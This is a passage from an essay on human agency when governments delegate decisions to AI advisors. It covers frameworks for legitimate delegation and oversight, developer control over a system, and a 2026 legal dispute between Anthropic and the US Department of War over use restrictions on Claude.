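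Tomašev and colleagues also want systems to slow people down deliberately, for example by making them justify an approval when the situation is uncertain. They recognise that people would start approving automatically if asked too often, so they would reserve these requests for important or unfamiliar cases. Like Bainbridge, they want people to keep doing some of the work themselves so that they can still judge the results.

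Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes five conditions: authorisation that the user can revise, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability, and the preservation of practical human capacities. Each comes with a question for assessors and a typical way to fail. Authorisation fails, for example, if a system gets its authority from default settings or from broad consent to a company's terms. Bounded scope fails if the system's activities drift beyond what the user first understood.

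The list overlaps heavily with the six conditions, but two differences are worth arguing about. Mateescu wants users to be able to reconstruct what a system did and why. Outside judgement requires less, because a hospital can tell from death rates that a surgeon is dangerous without knowing why his patients die. Results may be enough where they are frequent and clear, as in surgery. In strategy they are rare and ambiguous, so a council needs the reasons more, even though an AI system's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

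Mateescu also makes human skill a separate condition, which seems too strong for individuals. A man who has taken taxis for thirty years and can no longer drive still decides where he goes, because he can always call another firm. He needs a competent replacement to be available, but it doesn't have to be him. Members of a council don't need to be able to read satellite images either, but somebody outside the advisor does. If every government lets its analysts go at the same time, there may be nobody to replace the advisor. Skill therefore matters because judging and recovering depend on it.

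Mateescu writes about systems that act for people, and contrasts them with assistive systems, which leave people in direct control. An AI advisor is officially assistive. But if ministers approve its recommendations automatically, it differs from a system that acts for them only in requiring their signatures.

### The developer's influence

The company that builds the advisor is largely missing from these lists. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates two powers that are easy to confuse. Whoever holds the mandate can withdraw a system's authority to act on their behalf, while the system's owner keeps it running and can shut it down. A customer may hold the first power while a vendor holds the second, so a government could have full authority to direct its advisor and still depend on a company to keep it working.

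Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and the US Department of War have clashed over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and in March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

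Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. At a May hearing in a federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk. But a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

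On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

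The dispute was mainly about what the government could use Claude for, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic steered anyone's decisions. But a developer can influence an advisor, and the effect on agency depends on whether the user can see that influence. The government can read a written ban on certain uses, object to it and buy from someone else, so it can still make an informed choice. A bias that comes from training is much harder to find, and even the developer may not know about it. A council that insisted on a contract with no restrictions would remove the written bans but not any bias from training.

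The removal of Claude also shows how slow recovery can be. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. In the meantime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If one of the world's best-funded military organisations allows itself half a year to replace a system it has officially called a risk, a council can hardly count on replacing its advisor during a six-hour crisis. It would need a second advisor already installed, or people ready to work without one.

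People will disagree about whether a developer's limits reduce human agency or protect it. The department sees a company's veto over lawful uses as taking a decision away from officials who answer to an elected president. But the same veto may protect a citizen who fears mass surveillance from officials who are supposed to act for her. Both concerns are about people controlling other people through an AI system. A council that wants to know what it has delegated should therefore find out who else can retrain, restrict or switch off its advisor, and whether they have to tell the council when they do.
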